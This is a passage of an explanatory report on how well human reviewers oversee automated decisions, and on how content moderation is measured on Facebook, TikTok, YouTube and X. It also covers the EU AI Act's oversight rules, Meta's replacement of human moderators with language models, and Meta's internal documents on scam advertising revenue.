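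Workers caught 82% of spelling mistakes, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that they had to understand the rules to notice. If moderators are similar, they may reliably catch software's errors in reading words but often miss its errors in interpreting jokes.

Workers sceptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it, because they accepted fewer wrong suggestions. They also rejected more correct ones. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Offering a bonus of £0.75 to the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference.

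### Why reviewers miss errors

Time pressure is the most obvious explanation, but its effect is not simple. Half of the images in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment had a time limit. This did not make experts give up correct answers more often, but the resulting errors were larger and the experts relied more on the AI. Researchers often measure such reliance as

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate).

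A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has moved halfway towards the AI's estimate, giving the advice a weight of 0.5. People typically give advice a weight of about 0.3. In Rosbach and colleagues' statistical model, the AI's prediction influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did, and its influence grew under time pressure. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less.

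Moderators have about half a minute for each item at the pace that Schneider and Rizoiu cite. The workers in Beck and colleagues' study took an average of 48 seconds on each of the last seven tables and still missed most of the errors that required knowledge of the rules.

People pay less attention to a machine that is nearly always right, but reviewing its decisions can do harm even if their attention never drops. For example, a reviewer who catches 60% of a machine's errors and wrongly overturns 2% of its correct decisions will add more errors than they remove if the machine is wrong less than about 3% of the time.

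| Errors per 1,000 decisions | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Net effect of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 18 | 42 fewer errors |
| 10 | 6 | 20 | 14 more errors |

The same reviewer reduces errors when the machine is inaccurate but adds them when it is accurate. This comparison counts all errors as equally bad, so review may still be worthwhile if the machine's mistakes are much more serious than the reviewer's.

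Experiments rarely test how people check a machine that seldom errs, because researchers need enough errors to measure. The AI was wrong in 30% of the later mammograms and in four of the seven tables on which Beck and colleagues scored their workers. Reviewers of a machine that errs once in a thousand decisions may well be less alert than the people in these studies.

Reviewers also often lack information. In the hiring experiment, the professionals saw the same facts about each applicant as the AI did, so they had little basis for improving on its judgments. In interviews, they said they could contribute most by judging an applicant's particular situation and "soft" qualities, and they complained of getting no feedback on whether decisions turned out well.

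Explanations from the machine are an unreliable substitute for this information. Green cites studies in which explanations increased people's trust in an algorithm's advice even when the advice was wrong. In an experiment mentioned in The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

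Overruling a machine can mean extra work for the reviewer. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, half of the workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. These workers rejected fewer suggestions overall and missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy was no lower. Extra work may therefore discourage careless corrections as well as useful ones.

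Reviewers may defer to software more to avoid blame than to save effort. A moderator who overrules the software and leaves up a dangerous post is personally at fault, but one who follows it can blame the software. Reviewers may still be held responsible for faults in the design. Laux cites the researcher Madeleine Elish, who calls such people a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Green similarly argues that oversight rules shift responsibility from agency leaders to staff with little power.

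People who check automated decisions may lose the skills they need to do it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that reviewers keep their expertise by doing the work themselves, and the AI takes over that work. A lawyer who spends two years checking contracts drafted by AI may become worse at noticing a missing clause.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish clinics performed without AI before and after the clinics introduced it for other colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the change and 22.4% of 648 after it. The true fall could plausibly be between about 2 and 10 percentage points. The study did not assign patients or doctors at random, so other changes at the clinics may have contributed. The decline is still worrying because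 it appeared within months.

### What could improve oversight

Defenders of human review can reply that most of these people had badly designed jobs. A company could show reviewers the cases most likely to be wrong, give them time and authority, and test them regularly. The evidence that these remedies work is uneven.

Selecting which cases to review has the clearest rationale. If the machine that makes 10 errors per 1,000 decisions makes half of them in the 10% of decisions that other software rates as most doubtful, then 50 of every 1,000 decisions in that group are wrong. The reviewer from the table would correct 30 of them and spoil 19 correct decisions, so review would again correct more errors than it introduced. The other half of the machine's errors would not be reviewed. This approach also depends on the software recognising doubtful cases, which the experiments above did not test.

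The evidence on extra time is mixed. Removing the time limit made pathologists less reliant on the AI. Beck and colleagues found almost no simple correlation between time spent and accuracy, though slower workers were more accurate once the analysis adjusted for other differences. Slower workers also rejected more correct suggestions.

Reviewers need the authority to overrule the software, but authority alone is not enough. The US judges had it and often used it in ways that Green considers harmful. Authority probably works better when reviewers also have information the software lacks. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend giving reviewers clear guidance on when to overrule the AI and monitoring their decisions to do so, since overruling can introduce new bias.

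Changing how reviewers approach the task may also help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests giving people accurate expectations of a system and making them think slowly and deliberately. It also cites research showing that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour. Beck and colleagues, however, found that workers performed about equally well whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong.

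Planting errors is the best way to find out whether human oversight works. A company can secretly add 100 wrong decisions to a reviewer's queue. If she catches 60, her true detection rate is probably between 50% and 70%. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage. The experiments on doctors and online workers used the same method, so it can measure oversight. The experiments do not show whether regular tests make reviewers more alert, and a reviewer who catches planted spelling mistakes may still miss subtler errors.

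The World Economic Forum article proposes that people regularly work without AI to preserve their skills, just as pilots regularly fly without autopilot. This is plausible, but the article gives no measurements of how much practice people need.

Green proposes moving the main check to an earlier stage. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use in writing and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. This would stop agencies from assuming that individual reviewers are effective, though it would not make those reviewers better.

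### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is less demanding. It requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and policing. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, stop the system safely, and "remain aware" of automation bias. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

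The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This addresses several of the problems above, but neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Laux warned that a company could satisfy a checklist by handing its overseer two sheets of instructions, and said he would want to test whether the instructions worked.

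These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

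Annex III does not list ordinary content moderation or feed ranking, so for most decisions on a social platform, the relevant EU rule will remain the DSA's requirement that qualified staff supervise decisions on users' complaints.

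## Measurements of moderation on working platforms

Outsiders can measure moderation on a working platform mainly by tracking which public posts disappear or by analysing what companies publish about their own decisions. Tracking posts does not depend on the company's honesty, but it misses everything the company blocks before publication. Company records cover far more decisions, although the company chooses what to include in them.

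### Removals on Facebook around the Capitol riot

*Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* tracked which posts disappeared from Facebook. Another team had been collecting posts every day from the pages of 2,551 US news publishers and commentators, so the data happened to cover the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Between 14 December 2020 and 15 January 2021, these pages published over 2 million posts, which drew 1.6 billion reactions, shares and comments. Of these posts, 10,811 later disappeared, about a third of them along with the whole page.

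The researchers estimated how much engagement each removal prevented by looking at surviving posts from the same page. If those posts typically collected 80% of their engagement in the first 21 hours, a post that disappeared after 21 hours lost the other 20%. The researchers tested this method by pretending to delete 10,000 surviving posts, and their predicted totals were within 5% of the real ones.

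| When the posts disappeared | Removals per day | Share of engagement prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 14 December to 3 January (baseline) | 183 | 21% |
| 4 to 11 January | 146 | 26% |
| 12 to 15 January | 575 | 15% |

In the baseline period, half of the removed posts were gone within 21 hours, but by then most people who were going to react had already done so. The exponential model of exposure gives almost the same answer, 20% for a removal after exactly 21 hours, partly because its decay rate comes from the same Facebook data.

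On 11 January, Facebook announced that it would remove content containing the slogan "Stop the Steal". Removals then tripled, but almost half of the posts removed over the next four days were more than 30 hours old. Across the whole study, removing posts after more than 30 hours prevented only 0.6% of their expected engagement.

In the baseline period, 61 of the 3,843 removed posts had gone viral, defined here as receiving at least 14,600 engagements. These 61 accounted for 45% of all engagement with removed posts, yet they typically stayed up three hours longer than removed posts in general. In the hour before its typical removal time, a viral post gained an average of 1,583 engagements, compared with 7.5 for an ordinary one. Facebook could therefore have prevented much more engagement by reviewing the most popular posts first than by speeding up every decision equally.

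The study checked posts daily, which caused errors in both directions. The researchers could miss posts that Facebook deleted within hours, which makes moderation look slower than it was. A post may also have stayed up for as much as a day after the last check that found it, so some removals prevented less than the researchers estimated. They could not tell whether Facebook or the publisher had deleted a post, though the pattern of deletions suggested it was usually Facebook. The results cover public posts by news pages, not private groups or comments, and Facebook's systems have changed a great deal since 2021.

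### How long illegal content stays online

*Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) relied on company records instead. The researchers downloaded statements of reasons from the EU's public database for all of 2024 and kept those in which a platform said it had acted because the content was illegal. Each record gives the dates when the content was posted and restricted. The researchers fitted an exponential curve to the delays on each platform and used its mean as the expected delay.

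| Platform | Records of illegal content | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days |

These figures combine very different kinds of content. Copyright violations make up 92% of YouTube's records and had an expected delay of 276 days, compared with 12 days for hate speech. On TikTok, the expected delay was one day for content that endangered children and 54 days for fraud. The curves also fit the longest delays badly, so Truong and colleagues consider their estimates optimistic.

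To find out what such delays do to the spread of illegal content, the researchers simulated a network of 10,006 accounts with about 180 connections each, based on real Twitter data. At each step, an account can write a new post, reshare one from its feed or do nothing. Accounts prefer to reshare posts that are appealing, recent and popular. About 1% of new posts are illegal, and each of these faces the same chance of removal at every step:

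chance of removal = 1 − e^(−1/τ),

where τ is the expected delay, measured in steps. If τ is 10, for example, the chance is about 9.5% per step. When the platform removes a post, it vanishes from every feed. The researchers ran the simulation 70 times for each delay and compared the results with 70 runs in which the platform removed nothing.

Removal with an expected delay of less than nine hours reduced both the illegal content in people's feeds and their exposure to it by at least 95%. With a one-day delay, the number of times people saw illegal posts fell by only about 60%. When the delay exceeded 46 days, removal had no noticeable effect on the amount of illegal content in circulation. By this measure, removals on Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube had almost no effect.

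The exact thresholds depend on the model. The simulation's 60% reduction for a one-day delay is much larger than the 21% that researchers measured on Facebook for a similar delay. One reason is that an exponential distribution includes many very short delays. Posts in the simulation may also circulate longer than Facebook news posts. Truong and colleagues assume that illegal posts are as appealing as legal ones and equally easy to detect, and they leave out recommendations from accounts a user does not follow. Still, both studies suggest that removals after several weeks prevent very little exposure.

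More seriously, the records may not be typical. Over 99% of the records in the database cite the company's own rules, not the law, and Truong and colleagues had to leave these out to study illegal content. Their estimate for Facebook therefore rests on 8,613 records, although Facebook filed about 260 million records of all kinds in eight months of 2024. Platforms do not have to decide whether a post that breaks their rules is also illegal, so the cases they label illegal may be unusually slow ones, such as posts that their rules allowed and they removed only after a legal complaint. The 31-day figure is therefore not a good estimate of how long Facebook takes to remove an ordinary post that breaks its rules.

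The delays are also measured from when a post goes up, not from when someone reports it. The platforms' own transparency reports give median response times of under 24 hours after a report. Truong and colleagues conclude that much of the delay probably occurs before anyone notices the content. Germany used to require platforms to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours, but such a deadline has no effect on posts that nobody has reported.

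Strict deadlines can also lead companies to delete lawful posts to avoid fines. France's Constitutional Council struck down a law with short deadlines because of the danger to free expression. Truong and colleagues suggest that platforms immediately remove only the obvious cases and show doubtful posts to fewer people until a reviewer has assessed them. They also want the database to record when a platform first learned of a post and how many people saw it. Researchers could then distinguish slow detection from slow decisions and tell whether a delay mattered.

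### The EU database as an oversight tool

The European Parliament elections of 6–9 June 2024 offered a good test of the database. In their risk assessments, the largest platforms had described special measures for the elections, such as extra monitoring and dedicated teams. If these measures changed how much content the platforms restricted or how quickly they acted, the change should appear in the records.

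Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, looked for such changes in 1.58 billion moderation actions that eight platforms reported between March and October 2024, although the paper's counts for each platform add up to only 1.33 billion. They compared the number of actions and the average delay before, during and after the election period, and examined days with unusual peaks. They found no significant change that they could connect with the elections, except on LinkedIn.

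On 11 September 2024, LinkedIn restricted an unusually large number of comments for election misinformation. People made nearly all of these decisions, and the comments were several weeks old. The researchers could identify the reason only because LinkedIn had used a specific label for harm to elections. They could not interpret a peak in account restrictions on Facebook because Meta had cited only a broad section of its terms of service.

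The lack of change does not prove that the platforms ignored the elections. They may have taken measures that do not restrict individual posts and so leave no record, or they may have filed election-related decisions under general labels. Their usual moderation may also have been sufficient, though other monitoring groups found that false stories about electoral fraud continued to spread. The database was supposed to help the public distinguish between these explanations, but 1.58 billion records were not enough to do so.

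The records also contain plain errors. On a single day, TikTok filed more than 12,000 records that dated the moderation before the post. X reported that it restricted every item on the day it was posted, and that people made 99% of the decisions without automation. Most of these decisions concerned synthetic media such as deepfakes, which people cannot find instantly at that scale. X also filed oddly few records, 628,000 during the eight months compared with TikTok's 646 million.

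Other records are accurate but uninformative. The most general label, which covers anything outside the scope of the platform's service, accounted for an average of 43% of each platform's records in the database's first 100 days and 41% about a year later. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn never filled in the optional fields.

A company's different reports can also contradict each other. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but listed no fully automated decisions in the database. The paper proposes that software routinely compare the two. This would catch contradictions but miss a mistake that a company made in both places, so the paper also proposes comparing the records with original posts and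 the platform's internal data.

Some of the vagueness comes from the database's design. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, point out that a platform must choose one of 17 categories for each decision, including a general one for breaches of its terms. This general category has subcategories, including nudity and age restrictions, that overlap with more specific categories. Every post that breaks a specific rule also breaks the terms, so both choices are correct and the company has no guidance on which to prefer. Ranucci and colleagues recommend different categories for different types of service, and more compulsory fields.

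### What records of removals leave out

Even a perfect database of removals could not show what a platform missed. Suppose two platforms each remove a million posts, all of which broke the rules. One platform had 1.1 million rule-breaking posts in total and the other had 10 million. The first removed 91% of its violations and the second only 10%, but their removal records could look identical. To tell them apart, somebody has to examine a random sample of the posts that stayed up.

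Records of delay have the same weakness, because they cover only posts that the platform eventually found. If a company searches its archive and removes a thousand illegal videos from five years ago, its average delay rises, and it looks slower than a company that leaves the same videos up. A regulator who rewarded short delays might therefore discourage platforms from looking for old violations.

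Meta publishes two other figures that fill part of this gap. Prevalence is the estimated share of content that breaks the rules, or of views that go to such content. Enforcement precision is the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. The *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% for Facebook and about 92% for Instagram in the first half of 2026.

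About one removal in ten was therefore a mistake. Meta stresses that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted, but people post hundreds of billions of items each quarter, and 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million. The number of wrongful removals could be well below this limit and still be in the tens of millions. At the end of 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

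Prevalence is the better guide to what a company misses, but it depends on how reviewers label the sample. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the rise to better training and new procedures for reviewers. If that is correct, the old figures were too low or the new ones are too high, and users may have seen no more of this content than before.

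Meta plans to change the method again by using AI to help measure prevalence, starting with the reports after March 2026's. This could make much larger samples affordable, but it is risky if the measuring software has the same weaknesses as the moderation software. For example, if neither program recognises a new slang word for an illegal drug, the moderation program leaves up advertisements that use it, the measuring program counts them as harmless, and the published figures show no problem. People would still need to independently label a random sample to notice the mistake.

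### Meta's move from human reviewers to language models

Meta has handed AI both the assessment of new features before launch and the moderation of individual posts.

The first change became public in May 2025, when the US broadcaster NPR obtained internal documents. According to Fortune's (2025) summary of them, AI would take over from Meta's employees in assessing risks to young people and risks from violent content and falsehoods. NPR's report, carried by the public radio station WYSU (2025), listed growing competition from TikTok, OpenAI and Snap among the reasons for moving faster. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, thought some automation could help but warned that the quality of reviews would suffer if Meta went too far.

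Risk assessments of new features matter because a feature can affect every user at once. A reviewer who overlooks a flaw in a new messaging feature may expose millions of teenagers to strangers, whereas a moderator's mistake concerns a single post. Risk reviewers' performance is also hard to measure, since there are few launches to study and the harm may appear much later.

In December 2025, Meta reported that large language models (LLMs) had beaten both its existing moderation software and its human reviewers in a test on celebrity impersonation. On 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would introduce more advanced AI across its apps "over the next few years", wherever the AI consistently performed better than existing methods. It also said it would rely less on outside firms for moderation. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names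 Accenture as one of these firms.

The change then seems to have happened much faster than "a few years" suggests. Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) cites a June 2026 Financial Times report that LLMs had already replaced about half of all requests for human review at Meta. For some types of content, Meta aimed to raise the share above 90% by the end of 2026. These figures are shares of the cases that would otherwise have gone to a person, not of all moderation decisions, most of which software already made.

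Summaries of the Financial Times story differ on when Meta replaced half of the requests. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* says 2025, while UDN's *Meta加速AI取代人工內容審查 藉年省數十億美元抵銷龐大AI支出* says 2026. The later date is much more likely, because Meta was still describing tests in December 2025 and wrote in March 2026 that it was only beginning to deploy the new systems.

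The motive is also in dispute. The newspaper's sources said the change would save billions of dollars a year and help pay for Meta's spending on AI, but Meta says it wants better moderation. Both could be true. Any company would want a cheaper and more accurate reviewer, but the savings would also make a somewhat less accurate one tempting.

According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), experts still write the rules, train and evaluate the models, and make the final decision when someone appeals the loss of an account. With less practice on ordinary cases, these experts may lose skills, as the doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study seem to have done.

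### Meta's test results and its employees' accounts

Meta says that in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. Earlier, it reported that one system found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The new systems also cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the previous ones covered about 80 languages. Even a mediocre system could be a large improvement for speakers of a language that had little or no moderation before.

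Employees gave the Guardian a very different account in November 2026. According to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), they said the AI often misunderstood context, especially outside English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. Some teams had only half or two-thirds of their former staff. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Employees also said users now found it harder to reach anyone who could correct a mistake.

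These accounts come from a few anonymous employees, who may see mostly the cases that go wrong, but they can also notice problems that averages hide. Meta and its employees could both be right. As an invented example, suppose human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes on a set of test posts, 900 in English and 100 in other languages. If AI makes 20% fewer mistakes in English and 50% more in other languages, it makes 720 + 150 = 870 mistakes. That is 13% fewer overall, even though moderation has become much worse in other languages.

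The 13% also doesn't measure the total number of mistakes. If reviewers are wrong in 100 of every 1,000 removals, AI would be wrong in 87. If AI also removed twice as many posts, it would make 174 mistakes for every 100 the reviewers made. Before anyone notices, a flaw in one model can also affect far more posts than one reviewer's misunderstanding can.

Complaints from outside a platform are hard to interpret. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) cites the campaign group Repro Uncensored, which recorded 514 cases of suspected censorship on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. The increase could mean Meta made more mistakes, or just that more people had heard of the group and reported their cases. Infobae notes that the cases do not prove AI was responsible or that every decision was wrong. Of 296 cases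 in which people reported an appeal, only 98 had a documented reply.

Meta's published precision figures give its position some support, since precision did not fall on Facebook and seems to have risen on Instagram while AI was replacing reviewers. However, Meta calculates these figures itself, and a platform-wide average may hide problems in smaller languages.

### What an independent test would need

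Meta says it compares its AI with its most experienced reviewers, which is a demanding standard if those reviewers worked under normal conditions. Its published descriptions of the comparison do not give the number of posts, the languages or the definition of a mistake. An independent test would need to specify all three.

Outside testers would have to draw their own random sample of posts, including posts that nobody had flagged. Because violations are rare, they would also need an extra sample of posts likely to break the rules, and would have to adjust the results for how they chose the posts.

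At least two experts in a post's language should judge it without knowing what the AI or the human reviewer decided. The testers should publish how often the experts disagreed. If experts disagree on 15% of posts about politics, for example, an improvement of one percentage point may just reflect which experts the testers hired.

The testers would then compare the AI with ordinary reviewers who had their usual time and information. They should report wrongful removals and missed violations separately for each language and type of rule. If 10% of the reviewers' removals and 8.7% of the AI's are wrong, the testers would need to label about 7,900 removals by each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing all 24 official EU languages separately would take about 190,000 removals by each. Giving the same posts to both would reduce the number, and a test designed to detect only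 large failures would need far fewer.

The testers would also have to repeat the work whenever the model changed. Heise reports that Meta first used Google's Gemini for moderation and then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. A good result for Gemini would be weak evidence about Muse Spark. Because Meta trained its moderation models partly on earlier human decisions from appeals, the testers should use fresh posts and experts who had not made those decisions. Otherwise, a model could score well by repeating the reviewers' mistakes.

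The Oversight Board is an independent body that Meta created to review its moderation decisions. Writing for the Board in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues call for independent oversight and regular audits based on actual performance. They also urge Meta to publish its test results and show how its AI models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. They welcome the move to AI in principle, partly because it spares people from looking at horrific material and could reduce wrongful removals.

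### Community Notes

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its US programme of paying outside organisations to fact-check posts, Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* reported. Meta replaced the programme with Community Notes, in which users write the corrections. X already used a system of the same name, and Meta said it would start from X's open-source software.

A volunteer who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note, and other volunteers rate how helpful it is. The software publishes the note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This makes it difficult for one political side to control the notes, and the company does not have to decide what is true. But agreement takes time, and raters may never agree on the most divisive subjects.

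The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a US research group, analysed 1.76 million notes on X from January 2021 to March 2025 and found that X had published fewer than 10% of them. The proportion of English notes published fell from 9.5% in 2023 to 4.9% in early 2025. Published notes took an average of 14 days to appear in 2025, down from more than 100 days in 2022. A few very late notes can raise this average a lot, so the typical note may appear much sooner. Some unpublished notes deserved rejection because they were wrong or the post did not need correcting.

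Community notes on X limit the spread of posts fairly well once they appear. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed about 40,000 posts for which users had proposed notes and compared those that received a public note with similar posts that did not. After a note appeared, users reposted the post about 46% less than they otherwise would have. Over the post's whole life, including the time before the note, the reduction was only about 12%.

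These figures differ because notes appear late. If a note prevents 46% of the reposts that follow it but only 12% of all reposts, roughly three quarters of the reposts must have happened before it appeared. Facebook's removals in the baseline period around the Capitol riot came similarly late, after posts had collected 79% of their expected engagement.

Incomplete coverage reduces the benefit further. If X publishes notes on 10% of misleading posts (an invented figure) and each note reduces reposts by 12%, total reposts of misleading posts fall by only 1.2%, assuming all the posts are equally popular. Notes may still help readers who want to know whether a particular post is true, and they leave the post up for people to judge, but they are a poor way to stop a false story from spreading in its first hours.

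These results come from X and may not apply to Meta, whose users and volunteers are different. In a report on its European services updated in June, Meta (2026) said it was still evaluating how far to apply its January 2025 changes there. The Oversight Board had agreed to advise Meta on introducing Community Notes outside the United States, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*.

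## Company documents and court records on growth and safety

Outsiders can measure what a platform removes and how long it takes, but these measurements cannot explain why it doesn't remove more. A company that leaves a scam online may not have recognised it, or may have decided that removing it would cost too much. Internal documents can sometimes show which explanation is right.

Company documents reach the public in several ways. Some employees leak them to journalists. In US lawsuits, each side can demand the other's files and question its staff under oath, and judges sometimes unseal the resulting records. Documents also become public by accident. In 2024, Kentucky officials blacked out passages about TikTok in a way that let a radio station copy and paste the hidden text, according to NPR's *TikTok executives know about app's effect on teens, lawsuit documents allege* (2024).

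Leakers pick documents that worry them, and plaintiffs' lawyers pick ones that will help win the case, so the published documents are not a random sample and cannot show how often a company put growth ahead of safety. They are much better evidence of what managers knew and which options they considered, because staff usually write them to inform colleagues rather than to impress the public. Budget limits and measured rates are also harder to take out of context than an angry chat message.

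### Meta's estimates of its scam advertising

In November and December 2025, Reuters published a series by Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham investigating scam advertising on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The series used internal Meta documents from the previous four years, and its stories are available in full on the Pulitzer Prizes website.

In late 2024, Meta projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, such as illegal casinos and banned medical products. Staff also estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher-risk" scam ads a day, or about four per user. These ads, which showed clear signs of fraud, brought in about $7 billion a year.

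Meta's spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the 10.1% figure was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said Meta had later found that the true figure was lower, but declined to give it. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025. Meta removed over 159 million in the whole year, 92% of them before anyone reported them, according to IBTimes UK's *Mark Cuban Says Facebook Knew*.

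Stone's objection applies more to the $16 billion than to the $7 billion, which covers only the more obvious scams. The number of removals is hard to interpret without knowing how many scam ads remained. It also cannot be compared with the 15 billion, which counts each time an ad was shown, because Meta may show one ad millions of times. A fall in user reports is more encouraging, unless users stopped bothering to report, which they had some reason to do. In 2023, safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96%. The staff hoped to reduce this to 75%.

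Meta's written rules also missed many scams. When police in Singapore sent the company 146 examples of scams, staff found that only 23% broke its rules. The rest included ads for fake concert tickets and for jobs at companies the advertisers falsely claimed to represent. Better software for enforcing the rules would not have caught these ads, because the rules did not prohibit them.

In 2022, Meta classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem and told staff to focus on fraudsters who impersonated celebrities and big brands, because these scams might upset advertisers and public figures. This fits Madio and Quinn's model, in which a platform moderates most where its advertisers object. Stone said Meta had since greatly increased the number of people working on scam ads.

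### Bans, penalty bids and revenue limits

According to the documents, Meta bans an advertiser only if its software estimates at least a 95% probability that the advertiser is committing fraud. If the estimates are accurate, 100 advertisers rated at 90% include about 90 fraudsters and 10 honest businesses, and all of them can keep advertising. A 95% threshold makes sense if banning one honest advertiser is as bad as keeping 19 fraudulent ones (0.95/0.05 = 19), but the fraudsters' victims would probably choose a lower threshold.

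In 2024, Meta began charging suspected scammers below the threshold more for their ads, a method it calls "penalty bids". Advertisers bid for each ad space in an automatic auction, and the penalty makes a suspect's bid count for less.

A simplified version of Meta's auction shows the effect. Suppose the highest bidder wins and pays the lowest price that would still have won. For a thousand views, a suspected scammer bids $10, one honest shop bids $6 and another bids $4.

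| Share of the scammer's bid that counts | Winner | Price paid to the platform |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no penalty) | Scammer | $6.00 |
| 70% | Scammer | $8.57 |
| 50% | First shop | $5.00 |
| 0% (ban) | First shop | $4.00 |

With a mild penalty, the scammer's bid counts as $7 and still wins, but he pays $8.57, because 70% of $8.57 is $6. Users still see the scam, and the platform earns more from it. With a stronger penalty, the bid counts as $5 and the shop wins. The platform then earns less than it would without a penalty, but more than it would after a ban.

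Reuters reported that Meta sold fewer scam ads but earned more from each one. Stone said penalty bids were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower overall ad revenue. If so, they were not a way to make money from fraud. They also do less harm than bans to honest businesses that the software wrongly suspects. However, the scammers who can still afford to advertise are probably the ones who take the most money from their victims.

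Meta was also lenient with repeat offenders. A small advertiser had to be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, and some of the biggest spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked.

According to a February 2025 document, the team that vets suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue in the first half of the year, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The limit included revenue lost from honest ads blocked by mistake. Higher-risk scam ads bring in about $3.5 billion every six months, so the team would have reached the limit before eliminating 4% of that revenue.

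Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, but the manager in charge had told staff to be cautious because "we have specific revenue guardrails". Meta also planned, however, to cut the share of revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, which could cost far more than 0.15%. The limit therefore probably applied to one team's work rather than to everything Meta did about scams.

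### What happened when Meta cracked down in China

Meta's business in China provides the best evidence on whether the company lacked the ability or the will to reduce scams. The Chinese government bars its citizens from using Facebook and Instagram, but Chinese companies can advertise on them to people abroad. These companies paid Meta over $18 billion in 2024. Meta calculated that about 19% of this came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content.

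Meta set up a team to deal with banned ads, and in the second half of 2024 their share of its revenue from China fell from 19% to 9%. Then, after a change of strategy and what staff called a "follow-up from Zuck" (Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg), managers asked the team to pause its work. Meta disbanded the team, resumed admitting new Chinese advertising agencies to its platforms and shelved other measures that had worked in tests. By mid-2025, the share had risen to about 16%.

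Meta halved the share of these ads in six months, which it could hardly have done if it had been unable to find them. Based on 2024 revenue, the fall of ten percentage points was worth about $1.8 billion a year. It is less certain that disbanding the team caused the rebound, because there was no comparison group and scammers may have learned to get around the new checks. Some of the increase may have come from the new agencies. Meta found that half of the advertising from newly verified agencies, worth $240 million a year, broke its rules. Meta also chose to let these agencies in, though Stone said it stopped verifying new ones again in late 2024.

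Stone told Reuters that the team was always meant to be temporary. He said Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure and had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including China. In February 2025, however, managers dropped the goal of making ads from China as clean as those from elsewhere and aimed only to keep China's share of global harm from growing. Meta says it did so to focus on the most serious harms worldwide.

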